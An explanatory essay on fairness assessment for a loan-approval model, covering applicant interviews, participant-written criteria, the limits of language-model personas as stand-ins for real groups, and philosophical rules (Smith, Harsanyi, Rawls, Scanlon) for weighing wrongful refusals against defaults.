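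White participants gave the tweets lower racism ratings on average. However, people disagreed about as much within each racial category as across the whole sample. Two people with the same average rating could also disagree about which tweets were more racist. Political ideology and the belief that racial disparities come from lack of effort each explained part of the disagreement. People in all racial categories tended to agree that tweets with more aggressive language were more racist.

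The tweets were about immigration, which some participants may not have seen as a racial topic, and judgments of a lending model could follow a different pattern. Even so, anyone who wants to treat a single applicant as speaking for group B should now have to justify doing so. Group averages can still matter, since a consistent difference between groups may reveal something that one group overlooks. The lender should report the spread of answers as well as the average.

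The lender also needs to interview more than a handful of people. Suppose one in five refused applicants had the same serious problem. If the lender picks refused applicants at random, it has a 33% chance of missing that problem with five interviews (0.8<sup>5</sup>), 11% with ten and about 1% with twenty. Those figures are for refused applicants in one group, so including approved applicants and the other group takes several times as many interviews.

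Random selection from the lender's records also leaves out people who never applied. The lender would have to find them another way, such as through a debt-advice charity. People found through a charity are probably in more financial trouble than most, so the lender shouldn't average their answers with those of applicants, but they may know about obstacles that no applicant would mention.

### Letting people write their own criteria

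Members of the public can write their own tests of fairness as well as answer the assessor's questions. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, had 18 people do this for a credit model. None had training in AI, and 12 had previously got a loan. The researchers had built the model from 1,000 German credit records, so it had never made a decision about any of the participants.

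Each person spent about 95 minutes on the task. The researchers explained the model and the 20 pieces of information in the data, then asked each participant what fairness meant to them. Next they introduced eight existing fairness measures, stressing that these were only examples and shouldn't change anyone's original idea. Participants then used an interactive tool to turn their ideas into criteria and set a limit on how much unfairness they would accept for each one. The tool checked the model against these limits. When the tool couldn't express an idea, the researchers wrote code for it during the session.

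The participants produced 47 criteria, between one and five each:

- Eighteen were rules about what information the model could use, or how heavily it could weigh it.
- Fifteen applied an existing measure to groups the participant had chosen.
- Eight combined several existing measures.
- Six were new measures of the model's results.

Many of the groups participants wanted to protect wouldn't appear in a standard audit. One participant compared unskilled workers with everyone else. Another wanted to protect people over 65 as well as those under 25, while auditors of credit models typically treat only the young as a protected group. Some wanted to protect people with more than two dependants. Of the 15 criteria that used an existing measure, only two concerned age or gender.

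Three participants independently came up with the wrongful denial rate, which the researchers hadn't shown them. They applied it to all applicants together, without comparing groups. This is encouraging for the lender because it suggests that people without technical training can arrive at the number that matters most to a good borrower.

Other criteria would protect people less than they seem to. Ten of the 18 rules about information banned certain items, such as gender or whether the applicant has a telephone. But, as with race and postcodes, a model that isn't given gender can still refuse women more often. One participant suggested that lenders shouldn't even collect such data, except perhaps for statistics. Auditors need that exception, because they can't compare error rates for women and men without knowing each applicant's gender.

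Participants found the task demanding, rating its mental demand at about 12 out of 21, and some struggled to say what fairness meant to them. Their overall workload rating was lower, at 7, and they averaged 89% on a quiz about fairness concepts afterwards. So most people could do the task with researchers there to help, but a lender that just posted the tool on its website would probably get worse results.

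Thirteen of the 18 participants also took other people's perspectives, thinking about biases others might face, such as historical prejudice against women. Only five reasoned from their own disadvantages, including one who explained, "I'm an immigrant. I was rejected before for that reason." Imagining other people's problems broadened the participants' criteria, and Luo and colleagues recommend encouraging it. But a man who worries about bias against women is still guessing, so the lender should record whether each criterion comes from the participant's own experience or from imagining other people's.

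Luo and colleagues didn't tell participants how the model would rate them, to prevent the outcome favourability effect. A lender that interviews its own applicants can't prevent the effect this way, because they already know their results. It can at least interview both approved and rejected applicants and report the two groups' answers separately.

Each participant got a voucher worth $20, or about $12.60 an hour. A lender should probably pay more, since it is asking people to relive an unpleasant experience for its own benefit. It should pay them the same amount whatever they say, and even if they stop halfway. The lender also has to promise that nothing they say will affect a future application, and keep their answers away from the staff who decide on loans. Otherwise, people who still need a loan may tell the interviewer what they think the lender wants to hear.

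### What applicants can't see

An applicant can describe her own refusal well without knowing whether her group does worse. In the loan example with five positions, the model wrongly refuses 25% of good borrowers in group B and 10% in group A. If a woman in group B knows four good borrowers from her group who applied, there is about a one in three chance that the model approved all of them (0.75<sup>4</sup>). A man in group A who knows four such applicants from his own group has about the same chance of knowing at least one whom the model refused. She could therefore think the model is fine while he thinks it is biased against his group.

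So a lack of complaints isn't evidence that there is no discrimination. The interviewer should first ask applicants about their own experience, then show them the error rates for both groups and ask again. The applicants' second answers will be better informed, but the lender should keep both sets, because the way it presents the figures could influence the second.

People may also have got used to unfair treatment. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people have scaled down to what they can get. If lenders have refused a woman and most of her relatives for twenty years, she may describe another refusal as normal and rate it 2 out of 7. The assessor, who has never been refused a loan, might predict a 6. Under the scoring method above, the assessor's prediction of the woman's answer is wrong by four points, but the assessor may still be right that the refusal was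 a serious wrong.

Overruling everyone who doesn't complain would defeat the purpose of asking, and a calm applicant may simply have found a cheaper loan. To check for adaptation, the interviewer can ask not only how she feels but also what she did without, what she paid to borrow elsewhere, and whether she has stopped applying. He can also ask whether she would accept the same decision for her daughter. If she says she doesn't mind her own refusal but would be furious about her daughter's, her low rating probably reflects low expectations.

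### Language models speaking as a group

Interviews are slow, but a lender could have a language model play a hundred refused applicants within a few hours. The lender would write a persona prompt, which tells the model whom to speak as, and then ask it the interview questions.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested how closely such personas resemble real people. They collected answers from 3,200 people in the US and from four language models run in mid-2023. The personas covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some questions were about belonging to a group, such as what it is like to be a woman in America, and others were about political opinions.

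They also asked people outside each group to answer as if they belonged to it, so that they could check whether a model's answers were closer to what members wrote or to what outsiders imagined. The result depended on the group. For the question about life in a given group, they made 24 comparisons per identity, using four models and six measures of similarity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. GPT-4's answer to a question about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, included the phrase "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

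Wang and colleagues' explanation is that online text is seldom labelled with its author's identity, and that when a text does mention a group, an outsider may well have written it. If they are right, the lender has a serious problem, because an assessor who imagines a refused applicant's view is also an outsider. If the model has learned from text by other outsiders, its answers may match hers because they reflect the same misconceptions, and she could mistake the match for confirmation.

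The models also flattened groups, giving less varied answers than real members did. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only about three. Making GPT-4's output more random didn't solve this. By the time its vocabulary was as varied as people's, it was producing nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning.

The wording of a persona prompt makes a large difference to a model's output. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tried nine kinds of prompt on five freely available models, for 15 combinations of race and gender. The models gave more stereotyped descriptions of non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas than of others. When an English prompt asked one model to think of, say, a Hispanic woman, about 99% of its self-descriptions weren't in English. When the prompt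 gave the same identity through interview questions and answers, all of them were in English.

Interview-style prompts generally reduced stereotyping, as did using a surname instead of naming the group, so a lender that had to use personas should use one of these methods. But two of the larger models matched the spread of real survey answers worse than random answers would, often because they put nearly all the probability on one option. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, was still good at identifying the majority opinion. That might help a lender that wanted only the most common complaint, but the lender would miss everyone else's complaints.

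### Tests on newer models

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) ran a stricter test on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and on two Llama models. They gave each model a real survey respondent's demographic details and asked it to predict that person's answers. The questions came from a survey of American attitudes and a survey of values in 63 countries.

The researchers compared the models with a lookup table, which predicts the most common answer among real people with the same details. On the American questions, the best model tied with the table. On the international questions, all four models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. So a lender that has some real interviews might predict people's views better from the most common answers in them than from a model.

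The models also exaggerated how much identity matters. For instance, Americans' political views explain only about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Using the simulated answers to choose which group to target, as a marketing team might, the researchers would have picked the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. The lender could make the same mistake if it used a model to decide which applicants' complaints to deal with first.

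This exaggeration can occur together with flattening, although Chen and colleagues present the two as opposites. Suppose refused applicants rate their anger at 4 out of 7 on average in group A and 5 in group B, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. If the groups are the same size, the variance between them is 0.5² = 0.25 and the variance within them is 2² = 4, so group membership explains 0.25/4.25, or about 6%, of the variation. If a model reproduces both averages but with a standard deviation of only 0.5 within each group, the variance within groups is also 0.25, and group membership explains 50%. The model makes anger seem much more dependent on group membership than it is, even though both averages are correct.

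*Population Fidelity* (2026) reviews research consistent with this, in which models came close to average survey answers but missed much of the variation among people. So a lender can't validate its simulated applicants just by checking their average answers against a few real interviews.

Simulated applicants could even hide an algorithm's bias. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that language models reacted to every demographic detail in the prompt, and warns that an auditor could certify a system as free of bias using simulated data that is itself demographically biased. It recommends changing one detail at a time, such as the applicant's race, and measuring how much the simulated answers change. This would show whether the language model reacts to race, but not whether real applicants differ in the same way.

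Newer models have since come out, and some may do better. But the larger models in Chen and colleagues' study exaggerated the effects of identity at least as much as the smallest one, so buying a stronger model may not fix the problem. The results also apply only to prompts that list demographic details. A model given a long interview with someone might predict that person's other answers much better, but the lender would have to do the interview first.

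### Suggesting questions and supplying testimony

Perspective-taking prompts can also make language models produce less toxic and biased text, which is how Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used them in *Walking in Others' Shoes*. The method requires no retraining, so it suits commercial models that outsiders can't modify. The lender could try it on a model that drafts refusal letters. But a politer letter isn't evidence that the model has correctly identified what applicants object to, so success at this task doesn't make the model a reliable guide to their views.

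Language models are more useful for suggesting questions. In *A Matter of Perspective(s)*, Aoyagui, Stemmler and colleagues (2025) collected 101 descriptions of possibly sexist incidents and asked 104 people and four language models whether each was sexist, and why. They recorded which viewpoints each answer included: the victim's, the perpetrator's or that of the person judging. The newer models tended to combine more viewpoints in one answer than people did. An assessor who had thought only about the applicant might therefore find a model's answer a useful reminder to consider the loan officer.

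GPT-3, the oldest of the models, sometimes described personal experiences and identified itself as a woman. Those answers looked like firsthand testimony, but they did not come from a real person.

A suggested question can be useful whatever its source, because the lender can look for the answer. If a model suggests that refusal letters may not reach people who have recently moved, the lender can check its returned mail and ask applicants. The value of testimony, however, depends on the speaker having experienced what they describe. If the model writes "I never got the letter" in the voice of an applicant, the lender learns nothing about whether its letters arrive. *Justice After Identity* (2026) accepts that simulated identities may be worth studying but insists that they can't replace participation, and calls representation without voice or accountability "technocratic ventriloquism".

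The assessor should write her own list before asking the model for suggestions, so that she can see what it adds. Wang and colleagues found that personas with random details, such as a pet and a favourite meal, generally produced at least as wide a range of answers as personas based on race, gender, age or disability. So she could ask the model what might go wrong for a courier whose income changes every week, or for someone who shares a bank account with an ex-husband, without mentioning race. The interviewer can then add the best suggestions to the rating questions, which come after the open ones.

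The lender could also use a model to find confusing or repetitive interview questions before putting them to someone who has just lost her car. Wang and colleagues are more willing to accept simulated participants in pilot studies, or when taking part might distress real people. In the audit file, the lender should mark every item that came from a model and leave those items out of any count of what applicants think. If 8 of 12 applicants and 90 of 100 simulated ones complain about wrong records, it should report 8 of 12.

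## Weighing conflicting standpoints to reach a verdict

The lender can learn from interviews what refused applicants object to, but not whose objection should win when two people's interests conflict. An assessor who has spent an hour on one applicant's story may favour that applicant.

Batson, Klein, Highberger and Shaw showed this in 1995 with an invented interview. Participants heard about Sheri Summers, a brave and bright ten-year-old with a painful terminal illness. She was on a charity's waiting list, behind terminally ill children with a higher priority. Before the interview, the researchers asked some participants to imagine her feelings and "try to feel the full impact of what this child has been through". They told the others to stay objective. Everyone could then move Sheri up the list, which meant a longer wait for the children she passed.

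Hot Air's *Why empathy is bad* (2016) quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom's account, in which about three-quarters of those who had imagined her feelings moved her up the list, compared with a third of the others. Some of that gap may come from the instruction to stay objective, as in the Williams studies. But the children she passed were just as ill, and nobody had interviewed them.

In a companion experiment, participants assigned two workers to tasks, and some had reason to feel empathy for one of the workers. Those who favoured that worker agreed with everyone else that favouritism was less fair and less moral. Empathy seems to have changed their choices more than their judgments of fairness. This is slightly encouraging for the lender, because it can ask its assessors whether the model is fair and let somebody else decide whom to help.

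In *Against Empathy*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz concludes that empathy is prone to biases that can make it harmful, and that moral judgment doesn't depend on it. An assessor doesn't have to go that far. She can imagine each person's view to find out what is at stake for them, then compare the stakes by some other method.

### A lower threshold for group B

In the loan example with five positions, the model wrongly refuses 25% of good borrowers in group B and 10% in group A. Suppose the lender responds by lowering the score that applicants in group B need.

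| Group B | Current threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 450 | 540 |
| Would repay, refused | 150 | 60 |
| Would default, approved | 50 | 160 |
| Would default, refused | 350 | 240 |
| Wrongful denial rate | 25% | 10% |
| Future defaulters who get a loan | 12.5% | 40% |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 90% | 77% |

Both of group B's error rates now match group A's, at the expense of the repayment rate among approved borrowers.

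With the lower threshold, 90 more people get loans they can repay and 110 more get loans they can't. All 200 belong to group B, so asking whether the change is good for group B doesn't help much. An assessor who imagines one of the 90 will want the lower threshold, while one who imagines one of the 110 may well want the current one.

The answer depends on how much each error harms the person who bears it. Suppose first that the loans are small and unsecured. A good borrower whom the lender refuses has to borrow elsewhere at a much higher rate, which costs her $2,000. A borrower who defaults pays $1,000 in fees and has trouble getting credit for a while. The lower threshold then saves good borrowers 90 × $2,000 = $180,000 and costs defaulters 110 × $1,000 = $110,000, so applicants are $70,000 better off overall.

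Now suppose the lender takes borrowers' cars as security. A refusal costs a good borrower $1,000, but a default costs $2,000 because the borrower loses the car. The same change saves applicants $90,000 from fewer wrongful refusals but costs them $220,000 from more defaults, leaving them $130,000 worse off, even though the error rates are the same in both cases. Applicants break even when a default costs the borrower 90/110, or about 82%, of what a wrongful refusal costs.

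If the lender earns $500 on each repaid loan and loses $2,000 on each default, the lower threshold also costs the lender 110 × $2,000 − 90 × $500 = $175,000. Its owners might absorb this, or they might pass it on to the 1,260 borrowers in both groups who repay, at about $139 each. Those borrowers would never know they had a stake in the decision, and an assessor who listed only refused applicants would overlook them.

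### Four ways to compare the stakes

Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for weighing one person's standpoint against another's. All involve some kind of perspective-taking, but they differ on whose perspective to take and what to do with the result.

**Smith's impartial spectator.** Adam Smith described the problem that Sheri's case illustrates in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He imagined a man who would lose a night's sleep over losing his little finger but sleep soundly after an earthquake destroyed all of China, provided he had never seen its people. Smith's remedy was to view a situation as a well-informed spectator with no stake in it would. The spectator imagines each person's circumstances and considers whether that person's feelings are proportionate to them. If the spectator can share a person's resentment, that is a reason to think someone has wronged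 her.

The spectator would probably share the resentment of a good borrower in group B if the lender knew about the 25% figure and could have reduced it cheaply. He might also share a defaulter's resentment if the lender approved him knowing that most people with his score can't repay (only 45% of the 200 extra borrowers can). He would have less sympathy for an applicant who is furious about a badly worded refusal letter. Imagining the spectator helps separate justified from unjustified anger, but Smith offers no formula for choosing between two people whose resentment is equally reasonable. Two assessors who disagree could also each imagine a spectator who agrees with them.

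**Harsanyi's equal chance.** In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi proposed that a moral judgment is the choice a rational person would make if she had an equal chance of being anyone affected. She would choose whatever gives people the highest average well-being. She has to imagine having each person's tastes as well as their circumstances, so this is closer to imagine-other than to imagine-self.

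If the assessor might be any of the 2,000 applicants, the lower threshold gains her an average of $70,000/2,000 = $35 with the unsecured loans and loses her an average of $65 with the secured ones. If she might also be one of the people who bear the lender's $175,000 loss, her average is negative even with the unsecured loans. But Harsanyi counted well-being rather than dollars. If a dollar matters more than two and a half times as much to these applicants as to whoever bears the loss, the lower threshold is still better for the unsecured loans.

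**Rawls's veil of ignorance.** In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls also asked people to choose without knowing who they would be, a condition he called the veil of ignorance. But he didn't let them assume an equal chance of being anyone, and he thought this would make them choose cautiously. As *Cultural theory and political philosophy* puts the argument, anyone might turn out to be in the worst position, so people would make that position as good as possible. They would accept inequalities only if these were "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged".

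This is hard to apply to the loan. If being wrongly refused is the worst outcome, it happens to someone under either threshold, so the worst position is equally bad under both. Rawls considered a version that breaks such ties by moving on to the next-worst-off person. Under that version, the better threshold is the one that puts fewer people in the worst position, which is the lower one if refusals hurt most and the current one if defaults do.

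However, Rawls judged who was worst off by people's prospects in life, not by the outcome of one loan. If the future defaulters are the poorest applicants, they have priority even when a default does less harm than a refusal, and the lender should keep the current threshold. Rawls also meant his principles for the basic institutions of a society, and a lender may not be one. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* reports that scholars disagree about which institutions count. Some include only those that can use legal force, while others consider how profoundly an institution affects people's lives. On the second view, there is a stronger case for including a lender that decides who in a town can buy a car than for including one of fifty competing apps.

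T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an action is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, the assessor compares individual people's objections without adding them together. She weighs the complaint of one good borrower whom the lender refuses against that of one borrower who gets a loan he can't repay. It doesn't matter that there are 90 of the first and 110 of the second.

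Adding up people's losses makes a difference when the costs are close. If a wrongful refusal costs $1,100 and a default costs $1,000, applicants lose $11,000 overall from the lower threshold, but the refused borrower has the larger individual complaint. Adding up matters even more for the lender's loss, since nobody who pays an extra $139 has a complaint as large as the refused borrower's.

| Cost of a wrongful refusal, and of a default | Harsanyi | Rawls, if the heaviest loss identifies the worst off | Scanlon |
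|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 and $1,000 | Lower it | Lower it | Lower it |
| $1,100 and $1,000 | Keep it | Lower it | Lower it |
| $1,000 and $2,000 | Keep it | Keep it | Keep it |
| $2,000 and $1,000, while other borrowers pay $175,000 | Keep it | Lower it | Lower it |

The Harsanyi column rests on the assumption that a dollar matters equally to everyone. The Scanlon column reflects only the size of the loss, but Scanlon also cared whether people had a real choice. A defaulter asked for the loan, which weakens his complaint. But he may have reasonably taken the lender's approval as a sign that he could afford it, especially if the lender had his bank statements and he had never borrowed before.

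Philosophers who favor Scanlon's approach also disagree about whether to compare people's complaints before or after they learn how things turned out. Before the lender decides, none of the 200 extra borrowers knows whether they will repay, so each could regard the lower threshold as a gamble with a 45% chance of a good loan and a 55% chance of a bad one. That gamble is worth taking only if a refusal is at least 1.22 times as bad as a default, which is the same as Harsanyi's break-even point. I find the earlier comparison more natural for loans, because applicants choose to apply without knowing whether they will repay.

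The rules give the same verdict in the first and third rows, where the harms differ greatly in size and fall only on applicants. An assessor should therefore estimate the harms before arguing about philosophy.

### What people choose behind the veil

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) tested this kind of reasoning in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, which reports seven experiments with 6,261 participants. One used a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person off a footbridge into its path. Most people object to pushing. The researchers first asked some participants what they would selfishly want if they had an equal chance of being any of the six. Pushing would give them a five in six chance of living, and not pushing would give them one in six. These participants then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, and they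 approved of pushing more often than people who had not done the exercise.

Similar shifts appeared in a medical dilemma, a decision about self-driving cars and a real choice between a more and a less effective charity. The self-driving car experiment also tested whether perspective-taking alone could explain the effect. A car could either hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. People in the veil condition imagined a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian and a one in ten chance of being the passenger, which matched the number of people in each position. The comparison group imagined the same positions with the odds reversed. This took just as much imagining and arithmetic but didn't have the same effect on their later judgments.

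That comparison is relevant to the lender. An assessor who imagines being only one refused applicant in effect gives herself a 100% chance of being that person. The veil exercise corrects this by having her assume an equal chance of being anyone the algorithm affects.

Imagining an equal chance of being each person affected can also reduce self-interest. In later experiments during the Covid-19 pandemic, some of the same researchers asked whether a doctor could give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who had arrived moments earlier. Among participants aged 60 or over, 33% favoured the younger patient without doing this exercise, compared with 62% of those who did it first. Among people who had done the exercise, participants' age no longer made a detectable difference to their answers.

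In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) found that the veil made people more protective of the worst off. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies. Participants harvested trees for money in groups of four, in fields ranging from sparse to dense. An AI assistant could either collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players with dense fields, or help the players with the worst fields. Some participants chose between these principles behind the veil, before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

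In the second study, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.5). Three of the other studies found the same effect. After the round, the researchers gave participants a new field and asked which principle they would now choose. Among those who had chosen to help the worst off and would now earn less by doing so, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of people who had known their position from the start. The veil didn't have this effect on those who had chosen the largest harvest. When that choice would earn them less, 29% of the veil group kept it, compared with 33% of the other group.

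Rawls thought people behind the veil would prioritise the worst off, and Harsanyi thought they would maximise the total, so each seems to have an experiment on his side. The two results may be compatible, though. In the footbridge dilemma somebody dies either way, so concern for the worst off gives little reason to prefer one option. In the tree game the options differed precisely in how they treated the worst off. The veil probably makes people more impartial, and what they then choose depends on the options in front of them. (Bruno et al. (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, compared a version based on Rawls with one based on Harsanyi, again for self-driving cars.)

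The wording of the principles also matters. In the fifth study, Weidinger and colleagues showed participants bar charts of the two principles labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil had no detectable effect on their choices. That study had only 235 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect, but a lender should still worry that part of the veil's effect comes from phrases like "players who are most disadvantaged".

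For the loan model, the instruction might be: "You will be one of the 1,000 applicants in group B, but you don't know which. Under the lower threshold, you have a 9% chance of getting a loan you can repay that the lender would otherwise refuse, an 11% chance of getting a loan you can't repay, and an 80% chance that nothing changes for you. Which threshold do you want?" The assessor should see the estimated cost of each outcome next to its chance, and the text should not describe either threshold as the fair one.

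Nobody has tested whether this exercise undoes the favouritism in Sheri's case. The assessor isn't applying for a loan, so her problem is attachment to the person she imagined, not self-interest. An exercise that helps with self-interest might not help with that attachment.

### Whether positions are interchangeable

All of these exercises assume that an assessor can take someone else's position well enough to judge what it is worth. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young disputed this in *Asymmetrical Reciprocity* (1997). She argued that people's positions are not reversible, because each person brings to a situation a particular history and particular relationships to other groups, which nobody else can adopt for an exercise. Someone who tries will usually project her own fears onto the other person.

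Young's example was an Oregon plan to ration public health care, which drew on a telephone survey about the quality of life with various conditions. People without disabilities tended to imagine that life with a disability was terrible, while many disabled people thought their own lives were good. A veil of ignorance wouldn't have fixed this, because someone who assigns herself the correct chance of using a wheelchair will still get the wrong answer if she is badly wrong about what using one is like.

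The same could easily happen with the loan. If a well-off assessor imagines default as a catastrophe, she will put its cost at $10,000 and keep the current threshold. A borrower who has defaulted before might say that the fees were annoying but worth it, because the car got her to work for eight months.

Young recommended asking others questions and expecting some of the answers to be surprising, rather than concluding that people can't understand each other. Much of the objection is therefore to imagining instead of listening, and a lender can address it by using interviews and repayment records to determine the costs. Harsanyi could accept this too, since his chooser is supposed to use the other person's tastes.

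Part of the objection still holds. Losing $1,000 and being turned away by a bank for the seventh time are different kinds of loss, and an interviewer can't learn how to weigh one against the other by asking people who have experienced only one. But the lender has to choose some threshold, and even keeping the current one implicitly weighs the two losses against each other.

The assessor often doesn't need to know exactly how harmful each outcome is. The lower threshold makes applicants better off overall whenever a default does less than 82% as much harm as a wrongful refusal. If applicants' accounts suggest a figure somewhere between 20% and 60%, she can conclude that the lower threshold is better for them without narrowing the range. If the accounts range from 50% to 150%, she should report that the verdict depends on a comparison she couldn't make.

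### Starting from disadvantaged people's accounts

Some philosophers would also change where the assessor begins. In *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), Elizabeth Anderson argues for starting from the complaints people actually have, working out what causes them and looking for something better, rather than describing a perfectly just society and measuring the real one against it. Doctors likewise treat patients without a theory of perfect health. People who start from an ideal may miss injustices that their ideal gives them no way to describe, especially if they have never suffered from them.

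In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hanna, Denton and colleagues draw on Anderson and criticise researchers for treating race as a fixed attribute when it is the product of institutions and history. They want researchers to study the processes that produce racial inequality and to consider the perspectives of the people a system affects most.

For the loan model, this would mean starting with refused applicants in group B and tracing their complaints to a cause. A complaint such as "the bank has no record of the loans I repaid to my credit union" might lead the assessor to a fault in the data. If she had begun with a list of fairness measures, she would have compared error rates calculated from the faulty records.

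One reply is that disadvantaged people disagree with each other, as people within every racial category did when judging anti-immigrant tweets. Another is that an applicant's account of being refused still needs checking against the figures for her group.

The most awkward reply is about who counts as disadvantaged. Good borrowers whom the lender wrongly refuses make sympathetic witnesses, and a campaign group could probably help the assessor find some. People who took loans they couldn't repay may be poorer, more ashamed and harder to find. If the assessor starts with the accounts that reach her first, she may hear from the 90 and not the 110, and think she has heard from the disadvantaged.

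These are good reasons not to let one group's account decide the matter alone, but they don't justify starting with the lender's account, which has the same weaknesses and usually comes first anyway. A sensible compromise is to let disadvantaged applicants set the questions, require the lender to answer them, and use the evidence to judge whether the answers are good enough.

### Which disparities people accept

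Most people don't think every disparity is unfair. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about an AI system that detects cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was right 88% of the time and one trained only on Race B was right 78% of the time. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems. The first was right 88% of the time for both races, the second was right 83% of the time for both, and the third kept the original 88% and 78%.

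When the separate models were equally accurate, or when participants had no information about them, people preferred equal accuracy. When the separate models differed by ten points, the system that kept the gap got the highest average rating. It was rated clearly higher than the 83% compromise, which makes sense because the compromise is worse for Race A. More surprisingly, it also tended to be rated higher than the system that was right 88% of the time for everyone, even though that system helps Race B and harms nobody. Most of those differences were borderline.

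Participants also seemed to consider why the gap existed. When Race A had more training data and higher accuracy, the preference for keeping the gap wasn't statistically significant, perhaps because people suspected that a lack of data was lowering accuracy for Race B. The preference was stronger when Race A had more data but lower accuracy, which could mean that cancer is simply harder to detect in Race A.

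Tong and colleagues conclude that people judged parity unfair when the differences were legitimate. That goes a bit further than what they asked, because the researchers never told participants whether a difference was legitimate, and participants had to guess from the amount of data. Participants were mostly young people with some technical knowledge. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 didn't finish and others failed the researchers' checks. The study is decent evidence that some people accept some gaps, but it can't show that they are right to, or that a patient in Race B would agree.

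The experiment on job coaching tested whether people choose a different fairness criterion when they have to think about who benefits and who deserves what. Kandul and colleagues showed 109 science and engineering students in Zurich how an employment agency's model had allocated coaching places to Black and white job seekers. About half the students chose one of four criteria directly. The others chose a table showing who benefits from coaching, then decided whether everyone deserves an equal benefit or only people who would find a job afterwards do, and these two answers determined their criterion. Everyone then calculated the gap between the groups and rated the allocation's fairness from 1 to 7.

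| Compare the groups by | Gap, in points | Chose it unguided (of 54) | Chose it guided (of 55) | Fairness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct predictions | 5 | 19 | 6 | 4.20 |
| Share who got a place | 21 | 14 | 8 | 2.95 |
| Share who got a place, among those who would find a job | 9 | 17 | 31 | 3.44 |
| Share who got a place and found a job | 23 | 4 | 10 | 2.50 |

The guidance clearly changed people's choices, making them much less likely to compare overall accuracy. That criterion is a poor one here because it counts correctly refusing someone as a success for that person. Kandul and colleagues emphasise the last row, where the number rose from 4 to 10, but that increase could be chance, since a standard test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.09. The rise from 17 to 31 is larger, but three of the six possible pairs of answers led to that criterion, so people answering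 at random would have chosen it 27 or 28 times.

The guidance made no detectable difference to how fair people thought the allocation was. Their ratings varied with the size of the gap they had calculated. Everyone rated the same allocation, but those who had compared accuracy gave it 4.20 and those in the last row gave it 2.50. The groups chose their own criteria, so they may have differed in other ways too. Still, a lender that wanted a favourable verdict could probably get one by steering its assessors towards the criterion with the smallest gap. Assessors should choose their criterion, and write down why, before they see any figures.

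The students split almost evenly on desert. Of the 55 who had to decide, 31 would count only people who went on to find a job, and 24 thought all job seekers deserved the same. The equivalent question for the loan model is whether future defaulters have any claim to a loan, and an assessor shouldn't assume that everyone will give the same answer.

### When a cause justifies a gap

People's tolerance for gaps with a good cause seems reasonable, but a lender can offer a cause for almost any gap. The assessor needs to check whether the cause is real, whether it has to do with repayment, and whether the lender could avoid the gap at an acceptable cost.

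Suppose the lender explains the 25% wrongful denial rate by saying that applicants in group B have thinner credit files, so its model is worse at identifying the good borrowers among them. This may well be true, and it certainly relates to repayment. But many of these applicants have paid rent on time for years, and the lender could buy rent records for $10 an applicant. In a trial, the model with rent records approves 510 of the 600 good borrowers in group B instead of 450, and still approves only 50 future defaulters.

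The wrongful denial rate falls from 25% to 15%. The records for 1,000 applicants cost $10,000, and the lender earns $30,000 from the 60 extra loans, at $500 each. If the 50 defaulters are the same people as before, no applicant is worse off. All four rules favour this change over doing nothing, however much harm a refusal or a default does. The thin files explained the gap but justified only part of it, because the lender could have reduced the gap and made money.

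The remaining difference between 15% and 10% is harder to resolve. If no available record would reduce it further, the lender can close it only by lowering the threshold, and the assessor must again compare the harms of refusals and defaults.

The cause of a disparity can also excuse the lender without making the result just. If applicants in group B earn less because employers shut their parents out of good jobs, the lender didn't create the difference in base rates. It might still owe them something, such as a smaller first loan that lets them build a credit record, or the duty might fall mainly on the government. The assessor should say who has the duty, because applicants may have been wronged even if the lender did nothing wrong.

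### Writing the verdict down

A verdict such as "the model is biased" leaves out most of what the lender and its applicants need to know. A written form with four required entries would prevent this. For the loan model it might read:

1. **Unfair to whom?** Applicants in group B who would repay, and whose credit files are thin but whose rent records are good. This verdict does not cover applicants who would default, or people who never applied.
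2. **Compared with what?** The same model with rent records, which would wrongly refuse 15% of good borrowers in group B instead of 25%. The assessors also considered a lower threshold for group B and could not agree on it.
3. **For which reason?** The lender refuses these applicants because of a gap in its own information, and it could fill that gap at a profit. A wrongful refusal costs each of them between $1,000 and $2,000. The change would leave no other applicant worse off.
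4. **On what evidence?** A trial in which the lender approved a random sample of the people its model would have refused, and recorded who repaid. Interviews with 12 refused applicants, who described what the refusal cost them. No simulated applicants count towards these figures.

The second entry is the easiest to leave out and probably the most useful. Showing that a lender's model is worse than one it could be using by March gives the lender much more to act on than showing that it is worse than a perfect model.

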